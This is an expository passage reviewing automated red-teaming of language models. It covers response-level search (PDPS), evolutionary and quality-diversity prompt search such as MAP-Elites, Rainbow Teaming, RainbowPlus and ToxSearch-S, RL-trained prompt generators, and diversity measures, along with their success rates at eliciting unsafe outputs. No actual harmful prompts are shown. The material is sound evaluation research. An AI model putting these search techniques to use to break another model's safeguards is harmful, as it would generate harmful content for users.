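The judge also limits what BOA finds, since BOA steers its search towards the kinds of harm the judge detects. PDPS avoids this but fills part of its population with unusual but harmless responses. Hajra and colleagues suggest adding a judge's score to the quality term for prompts where unsafe responses don't stand out. With λ at 64, a judge's score between 0 and 1 would have as little influence as the current quality score, so an evaluator would also have to lower λ or scale up the judge's score.

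### Results for the same number of responses

Hajra and colleagues tested four open models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They took 100 prompts at random from each of four collections of harmful requests, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. A classifier built on the model Mistral 7B served as the judge. These are the average attack success rates over all sixteen combinations of model and benchmark:

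| Responses returned | PDPS | Independent sampling | Diverse Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83% | 45% | 43% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% | 61% |

PDPS beat independent sampling for every combination of model and dataset. With 16 responses, the difference was largest for Llama 2 7B on JailbreakBench (90% against 21%) and smallest for Qwen2.5-7B on MaliciousInstruct (89% against 82%). Random pruning would have done only as well as independent sampling, so these differences show that choosing for distance favours unsafe responses.

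Drawing 1,024 full independent responses also gave an average success rate of about 96%, so the 64 responses from PDPS preserved nearly all the successes. On Llama 2 7B with AdvBench, PDPS had the higher rate, 81% against 73%. PDPS can't beat full sampling on average, so this gap must come from chance or from a difference in how the two methods were run.

Hajra and colleagues appended the same random string to every prompt to make the responses more varied, so their high rates don't describe the original requests exactly. With 1,024 independent responses per prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gave at least one unsafe response to 98% to 100% of prompts, depending on the benchmark. Angell and colleagues got 63.9% from the same model with unmodified requests, even though they sampled almost ten times as many responses. They also used different requests and a different judge, so the random string may explain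 only part of the gap. Hajra and colleagues' comparison between methods is more reliable because every method was tested with the same prompts, string and judge.

PDPS also found more varied failures. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, the mean distance between unsafe responses to the same prompt was 0.47 for PDPS, 0.31 for independent sampling and 0.24 for Diverse Beam Search. These distances were computed with a separate embedding model, so the result does not merely reflect the quantity PDPS maximizes. PDPS was more diverse on all nine measures for this model. On the other three models, independent sampling sometimes did better on measures that count repeated words and phrases. For Llama 2 7B on MaliciousInstruct, 65% of the word pairs in the unsafe responses from independent sampling were distinct, compared with 61% for PDPS, although the PDPS responses differed more in meaning.

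Each average covers only the prompts for which that method found at least two unsafe responses, so the averages don't all cover the same prompts. PDPS may have met this threshold on prompts where the other methods failed. It also usually found more unsafe responses per successful prompt than independent sampling, and a larger collection of text tends to repeat more words. The word counts may therefore be slightly unfair to PDPS.

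### Results for the same number of tokens

If no response ends early, the 16-response schedule generates 94,208 tokens, enough for 184 full responses of 512 tokens, and the 64-response schedule generates 106,496 tokens, enough for 208. PDPS therefore had 11.5 times as many tokens as independent sampling in the first row of the table above and 3.25 times as many in the second.

Hajra and colleagues do not compare PDPS with independent sampling at equal tokens. They report independent sampling with 16, 64 and 1,024 responses, but the equal-token comparisons would be with 184 responses when PDPS returns 16 and 208 when it returns 64. Interpolating linearly between the average rates at 64 and 1,024 responses, with the number of responses on a logarithmic scale, gives rough estimates of about 80% at 184 and 81% at 208. By these estimates, PDPS has a clear advantage when it returns 64 responses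 (96% against 81%) and almost none when it returns 16 (83% against 80%). The true curve probably lies above the interpolated line, in which case PDPS would tie or lose when it returns 16.

Some of the published numbers support this without interpolation. In three of the sixteen combinations, 64 independent responses had a higher success rate than the 16 from PDPS while using about a third of the tokens. For Qwen3-14B on MaliciousInstruct, the rates were 84% and 77%. PDPS did better on Llama 2 7B. On AdvBench, it succeeded on 77% of prompts using as many tokens as 184 independent responses, while 64 independent responses succeeded on 18% and 1,024 on 73%. PDPS seems to help most where unsafe responses are rarest and evaluators most need help.

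The 16-response schedule is harder to justify than the 64-response schedule because its selection must improve more on random pruning. When unsafe responses are very rare, a schedule's success depends on how often an unsafe candidate survives to the end. To beat independent sampling with the same number of tokens, the 16-response schedule must keep such a candidate at least 184/1,024, or 18%, of the time, while random pruning would keep it 1.6% of the time. The 64-response schedule must keep it 20% of the time, while random pruning would keep it 6.3% of the time.

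PDPS compares less favourably when refusals end early. If every response stopped after 200 tokens, either schedule would still generate 86,528 tokens, mostly in the first 64 tokens of 1,024 responses. An evaluator could draw 432 complete responses with the same number of tokens. A shorter first block would reduce the total, and the earlier finding that the first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses or answers suggests this might work. But an embedding of a dozen tokens may capture meaning poorly, and the published sensitivity tests vary the sampling settings and λ but not the schedule.

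PDPS with the 64-response schedule also saved running time. On Qwen3-14B, it took 29% as long as generating 1,024 full independent responses when the maximum length was 512 tokens, and 8% as long at 4,096 tokens. Based on token counts alone, these figures would be 20% and 8%, the latter assuming that the first two blocks stay at 64 tokens. The extra time at short lengths is consistent with small batches leaving the GPU partly idle. On Llama 2 13B, PDPS took between 10% and 17% as long, with no clear trend across maximum lengths. Diverse Beam Search took about as long as PDPS or slightly longer, and on Llama 2 13B it ran out of memory beyond 2,048 tokens.

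An evaluator who can have only a few responses checked may accept a search that saves no tokens. But the comparison still lacks a baseline in which the evaluator draws 184 full responses, applies the same selection once at the end and keeps 16. This would use about as many tokens and would compare complete responses instead of openings.

### Prompts on which the search can fail

PDPS depends on unsafe responses lying apart from refusals in the embedding space. The evidence for this separation is mainly the plots already mentioned, which cover only six prompts, three for Llama 2 13B and three for Qwen2.5-7B. For one Qwen prompt, the unsafe responses overlap considerably with the safe ones. Hajra and colleagues describe the separation as an empirical observation without a theoretical guarantee, and suggest that better embeddings would make the separation clearer.

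The plots compress thousands of dimensions into two, which can exaggerate the gaps between clusters. They also show whole responses, but PDPS makes its largest cut, from 1,024 responses to 256, after 64 tokens. A response that contains only warnings in its first 64 tokens and then gives a harmful answer would look like a refusal at that cut, and PDPS would probably drop it. The success rates are stronger evidence than the plots, since PDPS could not have beaten independent sampling so consistently if unsafe openings usually looked like refusals. But they give little information about the unsafe responses that PDPS dropped.

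The method also requires the target model's hidden states and token probabilities, which normally only someone with access to the model itself has. Developers have this access during training, when Hajra and colleagues expect PDPS to be most useful. For a closed model, Hajra and colleagues propose computing the embeddings and quality scores with a separate open model, but leave testing this to future work. The evaluator would also need to be able to resume a half-written response, which some services do not allow.

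On a larger model, Qwen3-32B, all the response searches did poorly with AdvBench prompts. Sampling 1,024 independent responses produced an unsafe one for only 56% of prompts. PDPS with 64 responses reached 43%, compared with 15% for independent sampling and 13% for Diverse Beam Search. Selecting among candidates cannot find an unsafe response if none of the 1,024 openings would lead to one. Changing the prompt as well raised the rates of PDPS and independent sampling to at least 99%.

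Hajra and colleagues also compared response search with five prompt-search methods, on Qwen2.5-7B with AdvBench prompts. GCG had the highest success rate of the five, at 48%, and the others ranged from 15% to 29%. With 16 responses, PDPS reached 71%, Diverse Beam Search 57% and independent sampling 49%, and all three took less time than the prompt searches. Hajra and colleagues conclude that prompt search can't replace response search.

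The success rates alone don't support that conclusion, because each improved prompt was judged on a single response. GCG with one response did about as well as independent sampling with 16, which suggests that GCG made the prompts considerably more likely to produce an unsafe response. Success rose steadily as Hajra and colleagues drew more responses to the prompts from GCG and two of the other methods. This fits better with their view that the two kinds of search complement each other.

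## Searching over prompts with evolutionary and quality-diversity algorithms

PDPS keeps the prompt fixed, whereas an evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of prompts and improves it through repeated random changes and selection. In each round, the algorithm picks some prompts as parents, usually favouring those with high scores. It makes new prompts from them by mutation, which changes one parent at random, or by crossover, which combines parts of two. The target model responds to each new prompt, and a judge scores the response. The algorithm uses this score, called the prompt's fitness, to decide whether to keep the prompt in the population.

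Such a search needs only the target model's responses. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, class evolutionary algorithms as "black box" methods, which require only a way to measure how well a candidate performs. An evaluator can therefore use this kind of search on a commercial model that doesn't expose the token probabilities and internal states that PDPS relies on.

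### Why a single score leads to a single kind of prompt

Suppose a population holds 64 prompts, and in every round the better half survives and each survivor is replaced by two slightly altered copies. If one prompt gets an unsafe response, and it and its descendants keep outscoring the rest, its family doubles every round and fills all 64 places after six rounds. The other families have then died out, including any that was a change or two away from a different kind of failure. The question-writing model of Perez and colleagues converged on one trick in a similar way, but through training.

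Mouret and Clune report that evolutionary searches still tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions, although researchers have long tried to slow this down. For example, some raise the mutation rate when progress stalls, and others use speciation, in which similar candidates compete mainly with one another.

Selecting on one score can also make the search fail entirely. A judge might give partial credit to responses that discuss a harmful request without fulfilling it. Selection would then fill the population with prompts that get such responses, even if the path to an unsafe answer starts from prompts that score zero. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such a score deceptive. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart seems like progress but you have to push them together first.

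### Searching for novelty alone

Lehman and Stanley's remedy, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from the candidates before it. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour, taken from the current population and a record of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared. The record discourages the search from revisiting places. Only near neighbours count, so a candidate in the gap between two distant groups scores as novel. The mean distance used in PDPS can instead favour another member of an outer group.

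Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots that had to navigate mazes. The fitness score measured how close a robot finished to the goal, and novelty measured how far it finished from where other robots had. In the harder of two mazes, dead ends led close to the goal. Selection by fitness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4 and novelty search in 39.

This result depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search solved it in 2. Robots could keep reaching new places outside the maze without learning anything about how to get through it. Prompts are more like the open maze, because there are endless ways to write a new one and most of them will get a refusal or a harmless answer.

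Another of their experiments tested how finely a search must distinguish its candidates. They laid a grid over the closed maze and treated all end points in one square as the same. Grids of eight by eight or finer made little difference. On a four-by-four grid, the search took about three times as long but still nearly always succeeded. But when they treated all end points at the same distance from the goal as the same, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs, because this grouped together robots in quite different parts of the maze. Coarse categories can be good enough if they separate candidates that lead to different places.

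### MAP-Elites, with a small worked grid

Mouret and Clune bring the score back but restrict whom a candidate competes with. In their algorithm, MAP-Elites, the user picks a few features in which candidates should differ and divides each into bins. The combinations form a grid, and each cell holds the best candidate found so far with those features. This grid is the archive. After a random start, the algorithm repeats four steps:

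1. Pick an occupied cell at random and take its candidate as the parent.
2. Mutate the parent, or cross it with another.
3. Measure the new candidate's fitness and features, which determine its cell.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the occupant. Otherwise discard it.

Take a toy archive for test prompts with two topics and two lengths, where the numbers are fitness scores:

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
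|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.8 | empty |
| Harassment | 0.5 | empty |

The search then generates three new prompts. A short one about fraud scores 0.7 and is discarded, because the prompt already in its cell scores 0.8. A short one about harassment scores 0.6 and replaces one that scored 0.5. A long one about harassment scores 0.2 but is kept, because its cell is empty. The archive now holds prompts with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. A search that kept the three highest-scoring prompts would have scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but no long prompt.

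The weak prompt is also useful as a parent. Each of the three occupied cells is equally likely to supply the next parent, so the prompt that scored 0.2 is chosen a third of the time. If a mutation changes its topic to fraud, the new prompt fills the last empty cell and may well score higher than any other prompt in the archive.

Mouret and Clune found this kind of indirect route in practice. They evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns and compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a novelty-based method and random sampling, giving each method 20 runs and the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites filled the most cells and also found the best single network, even though the ordinary algorithm optimized only for that. They traced the ancestry of four good networks and found that the ancestors were often in distant parts of the grid. They called the paper a preliminary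 draft with data subject to change, but many later methods build on MAP-Elites.

A cell can stay empty because no candidate with those features exists or because the search failed to find one. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that the target model is safe on prompts with those features just because the cell is empty or its best prompt still gets a refusal.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to search for test prompts. Its archive combined ten categories of risk, such as criminal planning or self-harm, with ten styles of attack, or ways of framing a request, to give 100 cells with one prompt each.

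Random edits to the letters or words of a prompt would mostly produce nonsense, so a language model, Llama 2 70B, mutated the prompts. In each round, the program picked a random parent from the archive and chose a cell for the new prompt, favoring cells whose prompts were still weak. The model rewrote the parent twice, first to fit the cell's risk category and then to fit its style. The program dropped the result if its wording was too close to the parent's. Otherwise, the target model responded to it, and a judge compared this response with the response to the prompt already in the cell. The program kept the prompt that produced the more unsafe response.

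Samvelyan and colleagues used comparisons instead of scores because language models agree with people more often when they compare two responses than when they grade one, and because a prompt with the highest possible score can't be replaced by a better one. To reduce the judge's bias towards whichever response comes first, they ran it several times with the order swapped and took the majority verdict.

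Choosing the cell in advance removes the need to classify the new prompt, but the labels then record what the mutating model was asked to write. If the rewriting fails, a prompt can end up in the wrong cell, and the archive will look more varied than it is.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B got a response that GPT-4 judged unsafe. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98%. These rates count only the prompts that the search selected for each cell, after an average of 20 attempts per cell. They measure how well the search filled its archive and are weak evidence of how often the target models fail in ordinary use.

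Two reduced versions of the method tested the value of the archive. One wrote every prompt from scratch instead of starting from a stored one, and the other mutated prompts only within their own cells. Both had lower success rates against Llama 2 7B than the full method, which supports Mouret and Clune's view that candidates in one cell help the search in others.

The archive alone did not guarantee variety, though. The search also needed a filter, which discarded about a quarter of all new prompts because they resembled their parents. Without the filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the overlap in wording between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the search copied its most effective prompts into many cells with small changes.

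Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, an earlier method in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt for one specific request. With the same model writing the prompts, Rainbow Teaming got unsafe responses for 41 of 100 harmful requests and PAIR for 11, according to the classifier Llama Guard. With a stricter classifier made for that set of requests, the counts fell to 7 and 1. Rainbow Teaming found more failures under both classifiers, but the number found depended mostly on which classifier was used.

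Prompts evolved against one model often worked on others, especially when the first model was harder to break. Prompts from the Llama 2 7B archive succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, whereas prompts from the Mistral archive succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2. An evaluator who can't run the search on every model should therefore run it on the most resistant one.

### More prompts per cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changes two parts of this design. Each cell can hold any number of prompts. Comparing every new prompt with every stored one would then take too long, so the method goes back to individual scores, and a prompt enters if the judge gives its response a probability of more than 0.6 of being unsafe.

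RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming each ran for 1,000 rounds against four open models of seven to nine billion parameters, starting from six collections of harmful questions. Between 40% and 89% of the prompts in RainbowPlus's archives succeeded, compared with 3% to 64% for Rainbow Teaming. RainbowPlus also found far more prompts. On Ministral 8B, for example, it found about 10,400, while Rainbow Teaming found 100.

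Although both methods ran for the same number of rounds, RainbowPlus writes 20 candidates per round, up to 20,000 in all, while Rainbow Teaming as published writes one. RainbowPlus took less time on two of the target models and more on the other two, where it ran for 6.6 and 8.4 hours compared with Rainbow Teaming's 2.5 and 1.2. The success rates are not quite comparable either, because RainbowPlus keeps only prompts that have already passed its threshold, while Rainbow Teaming keeps the best prompt in each cell even if that prompt fails. The judge that decided which prompts RainbowPlus kept was a smaller model from the same family as the final judge, so the two may make the same mistakes.

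A collection with a hundred times as many prompts also doesn't necessarily contain a hundred times as many kinds of failure. Taking the best prompt from each cell, Dang and colleagues found about as much variety in wording as Rainbow Teaming produced on three target models, and less on the fourth. They did not report how varied the full collections were.

In another test, with 400 harmful requests, twelve models and ten new prompts per request, RainbowPlus succeeded on 81.1% of requests on average. The best of the nine other methods reached 77.2%. But on GPT-4.1 Nano, RainbowPlus succeeded on only 6.0%, compared with 20.5% for the runner-up and 3.3% for sending the requests unchanged. The results table doesn't include sending each unchanged request ten times, so part of RainbowPlus's lead over the unchanged requests may come from the extra attempts.

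### A search that does not need to search

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves short descriptions of prompts instead of the prompts themselves. Each description names a strategy, a disguise for the text and a few other elements, and a program uses templates to turn it into a prompt. Mutation changes one element and crossover swaps elements between two descriptions, so every result is a well-formed prompt that a safety team can read and sort. The archive has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six disguises and six length ranges.

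With 30 candidates per generation and up to 30 generations, the search filled 36 cells and had stopped filling new ones by about the twentieth generation. The highest fitness was 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge classed Claude's responses as ambiguous for every strategy. Mitra points out that selection can't make progress when every candidate has the same score. Any evolutionary search would have this problem on a model that always refuses in the same way.

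The evidence about the models themselves is weak. The judge only checked for refusal phrases and was wrong on about 12% of the 50 responses Mitra checked by hand. All the prompts contained the same vague placeholder instead of a real harmful request, so a high score shows that the model went along with the framing but not that it produced anything harmful.

The study also lacks an obvious baseline, which is to test every combination of strategy and disguise. Mouret and Clune write that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if the user can choose a candidate's features directly, because the user can then go through all the cells. Mitra's descriptions specify both features, and there are only 36 combinations. The 900 evaluations of a full run would have been enough to test each one 25 times and estimate how often it works. Evolution is worth using when nobody knows in advance which prompt will produce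 which behaviour.

### Training a model to write the prompts

Evolutionary search stores prompts, and the alternative is to train a language model to write them, with a reward for each prompt that succeeds. The trained model can then write prompts for requests it has never seen. Training has the same weakness as selection on a single score, because a model that finds one successful trick gets the most reward by repeating it.

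In the OpenAI study *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first had a language model write thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging success. They then trained a generator to pursue these goals against GPT-4 Turbo. The generator made several successive attempts at each goal, with the earlier ones included in its input, and got more reward for attempts that differed from them. To measure differences in style, the researchers removed the part of each attempt's embedding that reflects the goal and compared what was left.

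The total reward was the product of the rewards for success, difference and other qualities, so a prompt had to do reasonably well on all of them. Considering just the first two, a prompt with 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference would get 0.09, while a prompt with 0.5 for each would get 0.25. Averaging would have given both prompts 0.5.

These are the results for eliciting unsafe text, as judged by a moderation classifier. The diversity scores come from distances between embeddings, and higher means more varied:

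| How the generator was made | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no further training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Also penalized for resembling earlier prompts | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Trained on individual goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Trained on goals, with repeated attempts and the style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

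The last method produced much more variety, but its success rate was 17 points lower. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the responses met the specific goal, the success rate was only 3%, compared with 15% for the generator trained on goals without repeated attempts. The generators had mostly learned to set off the moderation classifier with whatever content worked, so the list of goals would be a very misleading guide to what the test had covered. The results also varied a lot between training runs.

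Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, looked for variety by training several generators one after another. Each generator receives a response y and must write a prompt x that makes the target model give it. The first generator's reward is the log-probability of y given x, and it soon learned to tell the target model to repeat the text. Later generators get the reward

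log P(y | x) − λ log Q(x | y)

where P is the target model's probability of giving the response, Q is the probability that the earlier generators would have written the prompt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A prompt that an earlier generator would probably write now earns less, so the next generator has to find something else.

The first generator succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on 98% of 50 harmful requests, using the best of 25 prompts for each. The next three used different approaches and succeeded on 88%, 80% and 86%, and the four together succeeded on 98%. Combining them therefore added variety without lowering the success rate. The prompts transferred well to a larger Llama model (98%) but less well to GPT-4o (at most 28%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26%).

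This reward helps find rare outputs because it differs even between prompts that almost never succeed. If one prompt gives an unsafe response a probability of 10⁻¹² and another 10⁻⁹, a judge who reads sampled responses will see only refusals from both. But the second prompt makes the response a thousand times more likely and so has a higher log-probability, which lets training make progress long before anyone could sample a success. However, the evaluator must specify the response in advance and have access to the target model's probabilities. Without that access to closed models, Li and colleagues could only test them with prompts trained on an open model.

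### Combining the two

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) train generators and also keep an archive. They divide 11 attack styles among four small generators. The archive has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, and stores the generators' best prompts as training material. Unlike in Rainbow Teaming, judge models assign each prompt to a cell after seeing the response it produced. A generator receives a reward only if its prompt gets an unsafe response and falls into the intended cell. The program periodically reassigns the styles so that each generator works on those it already produces most.

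They report coverage, the share of cells with a prompt in them, and the QD-score, which adds up the judge's scores for the best prompt in every cell. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average score of a stored prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B the results were:

| Method | QD-score | Coverage | Average per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 | 40% | 0.52 |
| Ruby Teaming, a variant that remembers past successes | 45.5 | 58% | 0.51 |
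| One generator, trained on the score alone | 64.2 | 58% | 0.72 |
| One generator, trained to sample prompts in proportion to reward | 80.2 | 74% | 0.70 |
| Four generators with an archive | 102.2 | 96% | 0.69 |

The four generators' prompts were no more effective on average than a single generator's, but they filled nearly all the cells (last column), which accounts for the improvement. The new method also kept its lead when a different model relabelled the styles, although this check reused the original safety scores, which came from the model that had provided the reward.

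The table doesn't prove that generators are better than evolution, because the methods started from different data. Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming started from the raw collection of harmful requests, which filled 11% of the cells. The generators had first trained on a version that PAIR had improved, which filled 37%. Wang and colleagues see the approaches as complementary and suggest training generators on evolved prompts.

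The choice between evolutionary search and a trained generator depends largely on how often an evaluator will repeat the search. Evolutionary search needs no training, but it must be run again for each new target model or set of categories. Training a generator takes more work up front. Wang and colleagues trained theirs for about 48 hours on two GPUs, and one experiment by Li and colleagues used a million prompt-response pairs before reward-based training began. Once trained, a generator can produce new prompts with little computation.

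An evolutionary archive covers only the categories that someone thought to include, so nobody will notice a kind of failure that fits none of them. A generator without a grid isn't restricted to listed categories, but it may drift towards whatever the judge rewards, and its omissions are harder to see. Most of these methods also test a prompt on one response at a time, so a prompt with a query risk of 0.001 will almost always look ineffective, and which of two similar prompts survives can depend on luck.

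### How far response search resembles evolution

The extend-and-prune search of PDPS also has a population, random variation and selection over several rounds, so it is tempting to call it evolutionary. The two differ in most other respects:

| Feature | Extend-and-prune response search | Evolutionary prompt search |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | An unfinished response to a fixed prompt | A complete prompt |
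| Variation | The target model adds sampled tokens at the end | Mutation rewrites any part of a finished candidate |
| Crossover | None | Possible, though not all methods use it |
| Copies of a survivor | Exactly one continuation | Any number of offspring |
| Selection | Distance from other candidates and token probability | Usually a judge's verdict, often within a cell |
| Memory | None, as dropped candidates are gone | An archive can keep candidates for the whole run |
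| Population | Shrinks at every stage | Stays the same size or grows |
| End of the run | When the responses are complete | When the budget runs out |

At its usual settings, PDPS selects almost entirely for difference and does not measure whether a response is harmful, which makes it a close relative of novelty search. In the maze without outer walls, a candidate could always find somewhere new to go in the empty space outside. At high temperatures, PDPS can likewise always find new incoherent text, which explains why it got worse. At a temperature of 1, the target model's own probabilities limit this drift, as outer walls would in the maze.

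PDPS does not improve its population the way an evolutionary search can. In an evolutionary search, a prompt that partly works can have offspring that work better. After enough rounds, the search may hold prompts unlike any in the first population, so it might make up for a poor initial set. PDPS only selects which responses to finish, so more rounds of selection can't make up for a poor set of openings.

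PDPS samples every response in full from the target model, so each response it finds is one the model generated for that prompt at those settings. This would no longer be true if an evaluator added the missing operators, for instance by joining the first half of one response to the second half of another. The combined text would not be a sample from the model, and its probability under the model might be so low that no user would ever see it. Evolving the prompt also changes what is measured, because an unsafe response to an evolved prompt shows only that the new prompt can produce one, and the query risk of the original request remains unknown.

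An archive would be easier to add. The first cut in PDPS discards 768 openings of 64 tokens each, which take almost no space to store. An evaluator could later generate the rest of a random sample of them and count how many become unsafe responses.

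## Choosing a measure of diversity and checking that the search has not collapsed

The results of a diversity-seeking search depend on how the evaluator measures difference. Prompts can differ in wording, meaning, topic or strategy (the way a prompt tries to get round a refusal), and their responses can differ too. A difference of one kind doesn't guarantee a difference of another. For example, a search can apply one strategy to fifty topics or reword one request fifty times. Two prompts with no words in common can get the same unsafe answer, and a single prompt, sampled repeatedly, can get both refusals and answers.

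Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether automatic measures can distinguish varied content from varied wording. They asked crowdworkers for sets of replies to the same message, some with varied content and others that repeated one idea in different words. In one repetitive set, a latecomer asks what they missed and gets five similar answers, including "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". A measure that counts repeated phrases barely distinguished the two kinds of set, and people did much better than any automatic measure. They also found that settings such as temperature mostly change the wording of a model's output, not its meaning. A higher temperature may therefore add fewer new kinds of failure than the varied wording suggests.

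### Measuring wording and meaning

Three short replies show how the common measures work:

- A: "I can't help with that."
- B: "Sorry, that isn't possible."
- C: "I can help with that."

Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams, or runs of n words, by the total number. A and B contain seven pairs of neighbouring words, all different, so distinct-2 is 1, the highest possible value. A and C contain eight pairs, six of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.75. The two refusals, A and B, therefore score as more varied than A and C, a refusal and an offer to help.

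Self-BLEU is the mean overlap between each text and the others. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) notes that it is 1 for identical texts and 0 for completely different ones, so a low value means high diversity. The overlap score, BLEU, combines the shares of single words, word pairs and longer runs that one text has in common with another. If we count only single words and pairs, A shares four of its five words and two of its four pairs with C, so their score is the geometric mean of 0.8 and 0.5, which is 0.63. A and B share no pairs, so their score is 0. Self-BLEU therefore wrongly rates A and B as more diverse than A and C, as distinct-2 does.

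Embedding distance, which PDPS uses for selection, is meant to capture differences in meaning. The evaluator averages the distance over all pairs of texts. If an embedding model puts A and B 0.1 apart and C 0.8 from each of them, the mean distance is 0.1 for the two refusals and 0.57 for all three replies.

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) compared twelve diversity measures with a language model's ratings of sets of sentences about everyday situations. The model's ratings matched human judgments 80.6% of the time. Measures based on words were reliable for well-written sentences but often gave high scores to nonsense, whereas measures based on embeddings were reliable for both. This matters in red-teaming because mutation and high temperatures can produce a lot of nonsense.

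Embedding distance has its own faults. Wang and colleagues warn that prompts with varied embeddings may still share an attack style or a risk category. The mean pairwise distance is also a poor guide to the number of groups. Two equal, tight groups of prompts 1.0 apart have a mean distance of about 0.5, while five equal, tight groups, each 0.5 from the others, have a mean of only about 0.4.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) concludes that diversity scores are not meaningfully comparable when the texts differ in length, so an evaluator should report the average length next to every score.

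### Counting kinds of prompt

An evaluator who has sorted the prompts into cells, topics or species can simply count how many of these contain a prompt. But a count gives a category with one prompt the same weight as a category with ninety. Two other measures use pₖ, the share of prompts in category k. The effective number of categories is

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

and the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two prompts drawn at random belong to different categories, is

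1 − Σ pₖ²

The sum in the first formula, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy. Dividing it by its highest possible value gives the normalized entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. Here are the results for 100 prompts and ten possible categories:

| Where the prompts are | Occupied | Effective number | Gini–Simpson | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in each category | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
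| 91 in one, 1 in each of the others | 10 | 1.6 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 50 in each of two | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

*ASPIRE* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, reports both the Gini–Simpson index and the normalized entropy. Isolated hits on rare categories barely raise the Gini–Simpson index, and normalized entropy stays low when a search covers only a few categories evenly. The paper calculates both measures separately for the consequence of an attack, its method and the place where the attacker planted it, which reveals when a search has found many methods but only one consequence.

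The evaluator must also decide which prompts to compare. *OpenRT* (2026), a framework for running many red-teaming methods, reports a diversity score below 0.001 for Rainbow Teaming, which was built to fill a grid with different prompts. The score compares the prompts produced for different requests, which *OpenRT* found virtually identical. A method that reused one archived prompt for every request would score this low even if its archive were varied.

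### Letting species form during the search

A MAP-Elites grid requires someone to choose the categories in advance. In speciation, the groups form during the search, from prompts that turn out to be similar. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, used this idea in ToxSearch-S, a program that evolves prompts to get toxic responses. It measures the distance between two prompts as

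d = 0.7 × (difference between the prompts) + 0.3 × (difference between their responses)

The difference between prompts is computed from their embeddings, and the difference between responses is computed from eight scores that a moderation service assigns to each response. Both differences range from 0 to 1. Two prompts can share a species if the combined distance d between them is below 0.25. For example, two prompts that differ by 0.30 but get responses with identical scores have a d of 0.21, so they can share a species. Two prompts that differ by 0.12 but whose responses differ by 0.6 have a d of about 0.26, so they can't.

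The program manages the species as follows:

1. The highest-scoring prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species of the nearest leader if that leader is close enough.
2. A prompt that is too far from every leader enters a reserve pool. It can still become a parent, and the program can later group it with similar prompts as a new species.
3. Each species keeps at most 25 prompts, those with the highest scores. Two species merge if their leaders become too similar.
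4. If a species supplies parents for seven generations without improving its best score, the program stops taking parents from it.

The reserve pool protects unusual prompts, which would lose a direct competition with prompts that the search has already refined for many generations.

The program usually picks parents from one randomly chosen species, so that the search refines one kind of prompt. When the best score stops improving, it combines one parent from each of three species. When the average score stops rising, it concentrates on the best species.

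In five runs per method, the highest toxicity score was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, and the search with species also covered more topics. A larger comparison in Shelar and Desell's *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found no reliable difference in the best scores of ToxSearch-S, its version without species and RainbowPlus, each given seven runs of 1,000 evaluations. Which method was more diverse depended on the measure. RainbowPlus's 50 most toxic prompts were further apart on average, but those from ToxSearch-S formed more clusters, similar to the example above with two groups and five groups.

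ToxSearch-S also ended with more species when four processes generated and tested prompts in parallel than when one process did all the work, but the highest toxicity it found was not reliably different. Shelar and Desell attribute the extra species to the irregular order in which the processes returned their results.

### Two measures of difference and two ways of grouping

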